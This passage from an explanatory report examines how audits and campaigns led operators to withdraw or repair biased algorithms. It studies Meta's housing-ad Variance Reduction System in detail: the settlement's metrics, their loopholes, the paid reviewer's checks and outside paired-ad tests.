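Most operators that abandoned a system did so by choice, although few publicly explained why. Johnson and colleagues describe large audits as highly effective, but they found that press coverage was critical in several cases. Oregon's human services department had spent four years on a pilot that predicted the risk of child maltreatment. It decided to drop the algorithm within weeks of an Associated Press story, after a US senator asked about racial bias.

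Companies withdrew consumer systems sooner than officials withdrew systems they used on other people. Twitter's users could test its picture-cropping algorithm, and the company almost immediately promised to act and later stopped using it. People assessed by a government algorithm often did not know it existed. Officials also found it harder to switch off a system when other procedures depended on it.

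If an operator refused to cooperate, campaigners could go to court, but this took years. After an algorithm cut disabled people's care budgets in Idaho, their lawyers spent 2,000 hours and more than $40,000 on experts before they reached a settlement.

Some operators repaired their systems instead. After outside researchers exposed the flaws in its sepsis model, Epic changed the model's inputs and the outcome it predicts. It also advised hospitals to train the model on their own patients. These changes went much further than adjusting a threshold, but they do not by themselves show that hospitals now catch more cases of sepsis.

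Redress was rare. Most operators did not reconsider the decisions they had made with an abandoned algorithm, and Johnson and colleagues found no case of compensation for harm that was not financial. There were some exceptions:

- British exam boards withdrew the A-level grades that an algorithm had assigned and used teachers' assessments.
- The Idaho settlement restored people's original care budgets.
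- Arkansas paid $460,000 to three people whose home care it had cut, but nothing to hundreds of others in the same position.

A system may also remain available after one customer stops using it. A month after Los Angeles stopped using the predictive policing software PredPol, its maker renamed itself Geolitica. Dozens of other American cities had contracts for the software. SoundThinking, another police technology company, acquired some of Geolitica's intellectual property in 2023 and still maintains versions of the algorithms.

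### Which audits led to visible change

Birhane and colleagues collected 341 academic audit studies from 2018 to 2022 and examined audit work by journalists, civil society groups, governments, law firms and consultants. Journalists had the most visible impact. Investigations by ProPublica and The Markup contributed to new regulation, to the legal settlement over Meta's housing advertisements, and to the end of a liver-allocation algorithm that favoured rich, urban patients. Civil society groups also had considerable success, often by going to court.

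The effects of academic audits were often unclear when researchers published the audits. Two exceptions were Gender Shades and an audit of 80 Million Tiny Images, a set of training images that its creators withdrew after the audit. Birhane and colleagues could not identify a clear impact from the commissioned work of Eticas or BABL AI, but consulting firms publish little about what they do for clients.

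It can be hard to tell whether an audit caused a later change. HireVue, for example, commissioned an audit from the consulting firm ORCAA and later stopped analysing applicants' faces. But it announced that change only after a privacy group had filed a complaint with the Federal Trade Commission, so the audit may have had little to do with it.

Audits had more effect when they named a particular system and made precise demands. Birhane and colleagues considered an audit's aims, scope and communication more important than whether an insider or outsider conducted it, or whether it took place before or after launch. Academics rarely told anyone what to change, and only 14% of the abstracts of their product audits mentioned accountability.

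Some of the journalists' lead may exist because researchers can find the impact of journalists' audits more easily. A newspaper that gets a law changed will report it, whereas an academic may publish a paper and move on. Journalists can also choose targets that are likely to provoke a reaction.

### Why 24 out of 40 is not a success rate

Johnson and colleagues looked for systems that operators had abandoned or that critics wanted them to abandon, then chose cases from different fields with enough public information to reconstruct the events. They stopped adding cases when they no longer found new themes. This is a sensible way to learn how withdrawals happen, but it favours campaigns that attracted attention, so the study doesn't show that 60% of campaigns succeed.

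Suppose 50 of 1,000 campaigns succeeded, a rate of 5%. If the press covered all 50 successes but only 30 of the failures, a researcher working from press reports would find 50 successes in 80 cases, or 63%.

Johnson and colleagues also counted a product as abandoned if at least one customer had dropped it. PredPol therefore counts as a success for its critics, although other police departments kept using it. The 40 cases are campaigns, and many of them did not depend on an audit.

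The review by Birhane and colleagues cannot be used to estimate the missing rate either. Their academic sample came mainly from computing conferences and left out economics and sociology journals, and they chose prominent examples from the other fields. They did not check what the operator did after each of the 341 studies. They also counted press coverage as impact, so an audit could qualify even if the system did not change.

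To calculate a real success rate, researchers would have to list audits as they began, including confidential ones, and check every audited system after a fixed period. They would also have to compare those systems with similar ones that had not been audited.

### Repair or withdraw

Jennifer Cobbe warned in Barcelona that audits cannot fix an inherently harmful system, and she asked which uses of AI a democratic society should forbid because they are "too dangerous", as Computer Weekly reported. Other critics argue that an audit can also make such a system look legitimate. According to *Fairness Audits as Theater*, an auditor who tests only whether a model is equally accurate for every group may legitimise a system that widens existing inequalities.

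For example, a bias audit of the cameras South Wales Police used at a peaceful protest could have given the force a good result to publish without counting anyone who stayed at home to avoid the cameras.

Defenders of audits can reply that auditors have also supplied the evidence for withdrawing systems. Many organisations cited Gender Shades when they suspended the sale or use of facial recognition, Amsterdam dropped Smart Check because of its own tests, and the DUO audits supported the refund. Without such evidence, critics would often have only individual complaints, which operators can dismiss as exceptions.

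This reply works best if the objection to a system is that it makes mistakes. An operator can repair those mistakes, but a more accurate surveillance system may do more harm to the people it watches. IBM and Microsoft had already reduced the errors that Gender Shades measured before they restricted facial recognition in June 2020, during mass protests against racism. Amazon also paused police use of its software during the protests. The audit had helped to make the technology controversial, but the error rates alone do not explain the timing.

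Opponents of a system's purpose may therefore do better to argue that it violates people's rights. A Dutch court ordered the government to stop using a system for detecting benefit fraud because it violated the right to privacy. Reducing the system's error rate would not have fixed that violation. An auditor can still help in such a case by showing what data the system uses and whom it singles out.

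Tech Policy Press' *AI audits need a power test not just a fairness score* proposes that auditors also ask who defined the problem and which alternatives the operator considered. Galdon Clavell's checklist already includes the second question. But an operator could answer both questions and keep using the system unless a court, regulator or elected body had the authority to stop it.

Withdrawing an AI system needs as much scrutiny as repairing one. When courts ruled against algorithms that allocated home care, officials had to create a new procedure and train human assessors in a hurry. Amsterdam went back to caseworkers whose biases it had measured but not corrected. In both cases, someone would have to audit the replacement to find out whether it treated people more or less fairly than before.

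## Meta's housing advertisements: one fix, two kinds of audit

Under a legal settlement, Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, changed how its software chooses who sees housing advertisements in the United States. A consulting firm that Meta paid checked the change and confirmed that it met the settlement's targets. Academics tested it from outside by buying advertisements. They found that the gaps between groups had narrowed, but also that advertisements reached fewer people for the same money.

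### How the bias came to light

An advertiser on Facebook chooses an audience (targeting), and Facebook's software then selects which members of that audience see the advertisement (delivery). The early complaints were about targeting. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that Facebook let advertisers exclude users by race, and the company faced complaints of discrimination from then on, according to Reuters (2022). In a 2019 settlement with the National Fair Housing Alliance, a civil rights group, Facebook limited the targeting options for housing advertisers.

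Bias in delivery is harder to spot because the advertiser doesn't choose who in the target audience sees the advertisement. Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination through Optimization*, isolated this bias by buying advertisements for different things with the same budget and the same target audience. If one advertisement was shown mostly to men and another mostly to women, the advertiser's choice of budget or audience could not explain the difference.

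Facebook reported viewers' sex and location but not their race, so the researchers inferred race from location. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, which later auditors copied. The auditor takes names from public voter records and uploads only Black voters from some regions and only white voters from others, so a viewer's region indicates their race. Ali and colleagues repeated their tests with the regions swapped, in case the regions themselves affected the results.

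The researchers requested the same audience for their lumber and supermarket cashier job advertisements. In the most extreme cases, the lumber advertisements reached an audience that was 90% men and 72% white, while the cashier advertisements reached one that was 85% women. Facebook's software favours people it predicts will respond, so it can reproduce a stereotype that no advertiser asked for.

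Miranda Bogen, one of the study's six authors, later co-wrote Meta's paper on its new delivery system, and another, Aleksandra Korolova, co-wrote the outside audit.

Facebook's first fix under the 2019 settlement was to modify "Lookalike Audience", a tool that finds users who resemble an advertiser's existing customers, and rename it "Special Ad Audience". Sapiezynski and other researchers tested the new version and reported in 2022 that demographic bias persisted.

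### The 2022 settlement

The US housing department filed a complaint against Facebook in August 2018 and formally charged it in March 2019. Ali and colleagues published their study the following month, so it did not start the case, but it gave the government public evidence about ad delivery.

The Justice Department sued Meta in June 2022 and announced a settlement the same day. It was the department's first case about algorithmic bias under the Fair Housing Act, which bans discrimination in housing. The department's *Justice Department Secures Groundbreaking Settlement Agreement with Meta Platforms* lists three complaints: Meta let advertisers target housing advertisements by protected traits such as race, and both its lookalike tool and its delivery software took those traits into account.

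Meta denied any wrongdoing but paid a penalty of $115,054, the most the law allowed. It also agreed to drop Special Ad Audience for housing and to build a system to reduce the disparities in delivery. If the two sides could not agree on numerical targets for that system, the settlement would lapse and the department could take Meta to court. They agreed on the targets in January 2023.

The lawsuit covered seven traits: race, colour, religion, sex, disability, family status and national origin. The new system measures only sex and estimated race or ethnicity. Meta could therefore meet every target while its software steered housing advertisements away from families with children.

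### How the Variance Reduction System works

Meta's system compares the people who could have seen an advertisement with those who did. It counts impressions, meaning each time an advertisement appears on someone's screen. For each group it calculates two shares:

eligible ratio = impressions of all advertisements shown to eligible users in the group ÷ impressions of all advertisements shown to all eligible users

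delivery ratio = impressions of this advertisement shown to the group ÷ all impressions of this advertisement

Eligible users are those who fit the advertiser's targeting and have seen any advertisement on Meta's platforms in the past 30 days. The eligible ratio is based on their advertisement impressions over those 30 days, so users who see more advertisements have more weight. If equal numbers of men and women are eligible but the women see twice as many advertisements, the eligible ratio is one-third men and two-thirds women.

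The variance (a different quantity from the one statisticians call by that name) is half the sum of the absolute differences:

variance = ½ × Σ |eligible ratio − delivery ratio|

Suppose the eligible ratio is 50% men and 50% women, but men receive 40% of an advertisement's impressions and women 60%. The variance is ½ × (0.1 + 0.1) = 0.1, or 10%. Meta would have to move a tenth of the impressions from women to men to match the eligible audience.

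The same formula can give a passing score when a small group is completely excluded. Suppose Black users account for 10% of the eligible impressions, but their entire share goes to white users when the advertisement is delivered. The variance is again ½ × (0.1 + 0.1) = 10%, which meets the looser of the settlement's two thresholds, while New York's impact ratio would be 0 because no Black user saw the advertisement.

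To reduce the variance, Meta changes what an advertiser bids. Each time a user is about to see an advertisement, Meta holds an auction and ranks the candidates by this formula:

total value = advertiser's bid × estimated chance that the user responds + quality score

Suppose a housing advertiser bids $2 for a user with a 3% chance of responding, and the quality score is 0.02. The total value is 0.08, which loses to a rival at 0.09. If the Variance Reduction System raises the bid by 20%, the total becomes 0.092 and the housing advertisement wins. The system lowers the bid for a user who resembles people the advertisement has already reached too often.

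Meta estimates race from surnames and postcodes to measure the variance, but the part of the system that adjusts bids does not receive any individual's sex or race. It receives the latest variance and a numerical summary of the user, and has learned from past data which adjustment is likely to help. Meta does not tell advertisers about these adjustments or how they affect the price.

The targets concern coverage, the percentage of housing advertisements whose variance is within a threshold. The U.S. Department of Justice (2023) set them out in a letter to the court, with lower targets during 2023 and the final ones from the end of that year. These are the final targets for advertisements with more than 1,000 impressions, beside the results that the reviewer confirmed for May to August 2024:

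| | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sex, variance of at most 10% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Sex, variance of at most 5% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Estimated race, variance of at most 10% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Estimated race, variance of at most 5% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Slightly lower targets apply to all advertisements with at least 300 impressions, and no targets apply to those with fewer. Up to 19% of the larger advertisements may exceed a variance of 10% by race, and the targets don't limit by how much.

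### What the paid reviewer could check

Meta proposed the consulting firm Guidehouse as reviewer and pays its fees, and the Justice Department approved the choice. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* (2022) required a firm with expertise in algorithmic fairness that neither side had already used in the case. The department could object to Meta's choice, which made it harder for Meta to pick a lenient reviewer. Most commissioned audits lack this safeguard. Meta also had to supply any information needed to verify compliance, and a judge could settle disputes over that information.

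Guidehouse's fifth report, *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024), describes two checks. Guidehouse first invented 10 million users and 10,000 housing advertisements to compare Meta's methods for sampling users and estimating race with its own. For real advertisements, Meta supplied one row of totals per advertisement, showing the impressions in each group, and Guidehouse used these to recalculate the variance and coverage. Its figures matched Meta's on all eight targets, to a tenth of a percentage point.

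That match shows that Meta did the sums correctly, but if Meta had miscounted who saw an advertisement, both sets of figures would contain the same mistake. Guidehouse had no individual records and ran no advertisements of its own. Imana and colleagues add that it received no information about costs.

They also describe the reviewer as simply repeating Meta's calculations, which is a little unfair. Besides its tests on invented users, Guidehouse noticed that some impressions dropped out of the calculation, for example because Meta could not estimate the viewer's race. It recalculated coverage assuming that every advertisement with a large discrepancy, or too small a sample of eligible users, had failed. For advertisements with at least 300 impressions, coverage by race at the 10% threshold fell from 83.8% to 83.0%, still above the target of 80.1%. New York's hiring law does not require this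 check on missing data.

The method of estimating race mattered more. Meta assigns someone to a group if the estimated probability that they belong to it is at least 50%. When Guidehouse used 60% on its invented data, coverage changed by about two percentage points, up at one threshold and down at the other. Guidehouse accepted Meta's choice of 50% as standard practice.

Meta also adds random noise to its figures so that nobody can work out an individual's estimated race. Imana and colleagues object that this protects little, since anyone who knows a person's surname and postcode can estimate their race with the same public method. Meta could also blame the noise if an outsider's results differ from its own. They write that Meta did not tell the reviewer how much noise it used, but Guidehouse states that Meta's agreement with the department on the targets defines the noise settings.

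Coverage is weak evidence of how much difference the system has made, because the targets require a certain level, not a certain improvement. If most housing advertisements already had a low variance by sex, Meta could have met those targets with little effort. Measuring the system's effect required comparing delivery with and without it.

### Running the same advertisement twice

Imana and colleagues found a way to switch the system on and off from outside Meta. Meta applies it to any advertisement that the advertiser declares as housing, so the researchers ran each advertisement twice, once with the declaration and once without. Because Meta requires advertisers to declare real housing advertisements, they used advertisements for other things.

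They used six advertisements: a hair product associated with Black women, golf, two universities, insurance and a financial product. They drew each audience from North Carolina's voter records, with 7,500 each of Black women, Black men, white women and white men. Each advertisement ran for 24 hours on a budget of $20 and received about 1,500 impressions on average. They ran 36 pairs, testing each of the six advertisements on three different audiences, separately for sex and race.

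In all 18 tests by race, the system reduced the variance from above 10% to below 10%, and in 15 of them to below 5%. In the tests by sex, the variance was already below 5% without the system for 15 of 18 advertisements. At least for advertisements like these, Meta's system would account for little of the high coverage by sex in the official reports.

The researchers could not see Meta's eligible ratio, so they estimated it from the average delivery of all their advertisements with the system on. This method is partly circular, because those advertisements will naturally be close to their own average. But the researchers also checked how many people on their uploaded lists Meta could match to accounts, and got almost the same figures. The eligible audience was 42% Black by the main estimate and 43% by the check.

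The result for the hair product ad does not depend on this estimate. Without the system, 60–65% of the ad's impressions among Black and white users went to Black users. When the researchers declared the ad as housing, the figure was 43–44%.

They then declared the same advertisement to be for employment or credit. Meta had voluntarily promised to extend the system to both, but the share for Black users was still 55–60%, much closer to the result without the system. The test used only one advertisement and three audiences, but it suggests that Meta applied the system more weakly where no settlement set targets. The official reviewer would not have noticed this, because it was responsible only for housing advertisements.

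### The price of lower variance

With the system on, an advertisement reached 9.82% fewer people on average, and the cost of reaching 1,000 people rose by 12.02%. These are largely the same finding, since if $20 reaches 902 people instead of 1,000, each person costs about 11% more. The effect appeared in most but not all pairs.

The size of the effect for real housing advertisements is uncertain. The researchers sent the two advertisements in each pair to different audiences to keep them from bidding against each other, so competition from other advertisers may also have differed. The system took a few hours to start working, a substantial part of a 24-hour test. An advertisement that runs for a month might lose more people or fewer.

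The settlement allows such a loss because its formula uses only shares. Suppose men and women each have an eligible ratio of 50%, and an advertisement appears once to each of 1,000 people:

| | Men | Women | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any correction | 600 | 400 | 10% |
| Meta moves 100 impressions to women | 500 | 500 | 0% |
| Meta removes 200 impressions from men | 400 | 400 | 0% |

Both corrections get a perfect score, but in the last row no more women see the advertisement and 200 fewer men do. Researchers call this levelling down. Imana and colleagues looked for it in their six tests of the hair product. In four, both groups saw less of the advertisement with the system on. In another, one group saw substantially less of it, without a comparable gain for the other.

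Defenders of the settlement could call equal shares a success even if the total falls, because the Fair Housing Act forbids discrimination and does not guarantee anyone a certain number of advertisements. But the Justice Department brought the case because people were missing housing opportunities, and they will still miss them if the shares are equalized only by showing fewer advertisements to others.

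Counting impressions instead of people creates another loophole. If Meta showed an advertisement once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman, each group would have 100 impressions. If each group's eligible ratio were 50%, the variance would be zero.

The targets also count every advertisement equally, however many impressions it gets. To show how much this could matter, Imana and colleagues used about 33,000 political advertisements with 1.3 billion impressions in total. If Meta left the 19% with the most impressions uncorrected, as the 10% target for race would permit, 78.9% of all impressions would escape the correction, compared with about 19% if the uncorrected advertisements were chosen at random.

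Imana and colleagues have no evidence that Meta does this, and housing advertisements may vary less in size than political ones. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department and Meta Platforms Inc. Reach Key Agreement* also states that the system will operate on all housing advertisements, but coverage figures would not show whether it worked less well on the largest ones. Imana and colleagues recommend setting separate targets for small and large advertisements and having the reviewer compare the sizes of those that pass and fail. They also recommend measuring variance by the number of people reached.

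### Splitting the budget

To find out whether fairer delivery has to cost more, Imana and colleagues tried a simpler method. They split a $20 budget into four $5 campaigns, one each for Black men, Black women, white men and white women. They compared the combined results with those of a single $20 campaign that used Meta's system, and repeated the comparison 36 times with the same six advertisements.

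Splitting the budget reached more people than Meta's system did in the vast majority of comparisons, for Black, white, male and female users alike. Since the budgets were equal, Meta's system also cost more per person reached. The loss of reach therefore seems to come from how Meta designed its system, and other designs could avoid it.

Imana and colleagues acknowledge that this alternative is unfinished. Equal budgets do not guarantee equal impressions, because some groups may cost more to reach. An advertiser usually does not know the race of its audience. The number of separate campaigns also grows quickly as more traits are included. The settlement forbids Meta from giving housing advertisers targeting options that describe race or sex, so Meta would have to split the budget itself.

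Running a separate campaign for each race might create a legal problem. One of the Justice Department's original complaints was that Meta deliberately classified users by protected traits. Separate campaigns would do this much more openly than adjusting bids without individual data on race, even if the purpose was to include people. Imana and colleagues also suggest less drastic changes, such as forbidding the system to reduce an advertisement's total impressions, or having Meta share the extra cost with advertisers.

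### Meta's account and the end of supervision

Meta presented the system as a voluntary improvement as well as a legal duty. In January 2023 Roy Austin Jr, its vice president of civil rights, said that Meta had launched it, after more than a year of work with the Justice Department, to help advance "the equitable distribution of ads". In the same statement, which TipRanks' *Meta Platforms issues update on ads fairness efforts* reproduces in part, he also announced that Meta would extend the system to employment and credit ads.

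Both audits support Meta's claim that the system makes delivery of housing advertisements more even, but neither measured whether more people from any group found a home.

Court supervision was due to end on June 27, 2026. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc* includes a November 2025 copy of the court record, which shows no filings after January 2023. Ending the settlement early would have needed the court's approval, so it was probably still in force in November 2025.

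The public reports seem to have stopped long before the settlement expired. The U.S. Department of Justice's web page on the case lists five reviews by Guidehouse, the last from October 2024 with an update that December. A separate page by the department's prosecutors, *Updates On Meta Platforms, Inc.'s Compliance With Settlement Agreement* (2025), was still dated January 24, 2025 a year later. Meta had to submit a compliance report every four months, so Guidehouse should have completed at least four more reviews before the settlement expired. It may have completed them without their being published, since the agreement's reporting rules require Guidehouse to send its conclusions to Meta and the department but do not require anyone to publish them.

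The settlement bound Meta for only four years. Unless the parties extended it, Meta no longer has to meet the targets or pay a reviewer, though the Fair Housing Act still applies. It is unclear whether Meta still runs the system.

An outsider could check whether Meta has switched the system off by repeating the paired test. If declaring an advertisement as housing no longer changes who sees it, Meta probably has. At $20 an advertisement, running all 36 pairs again would cost $1,440.
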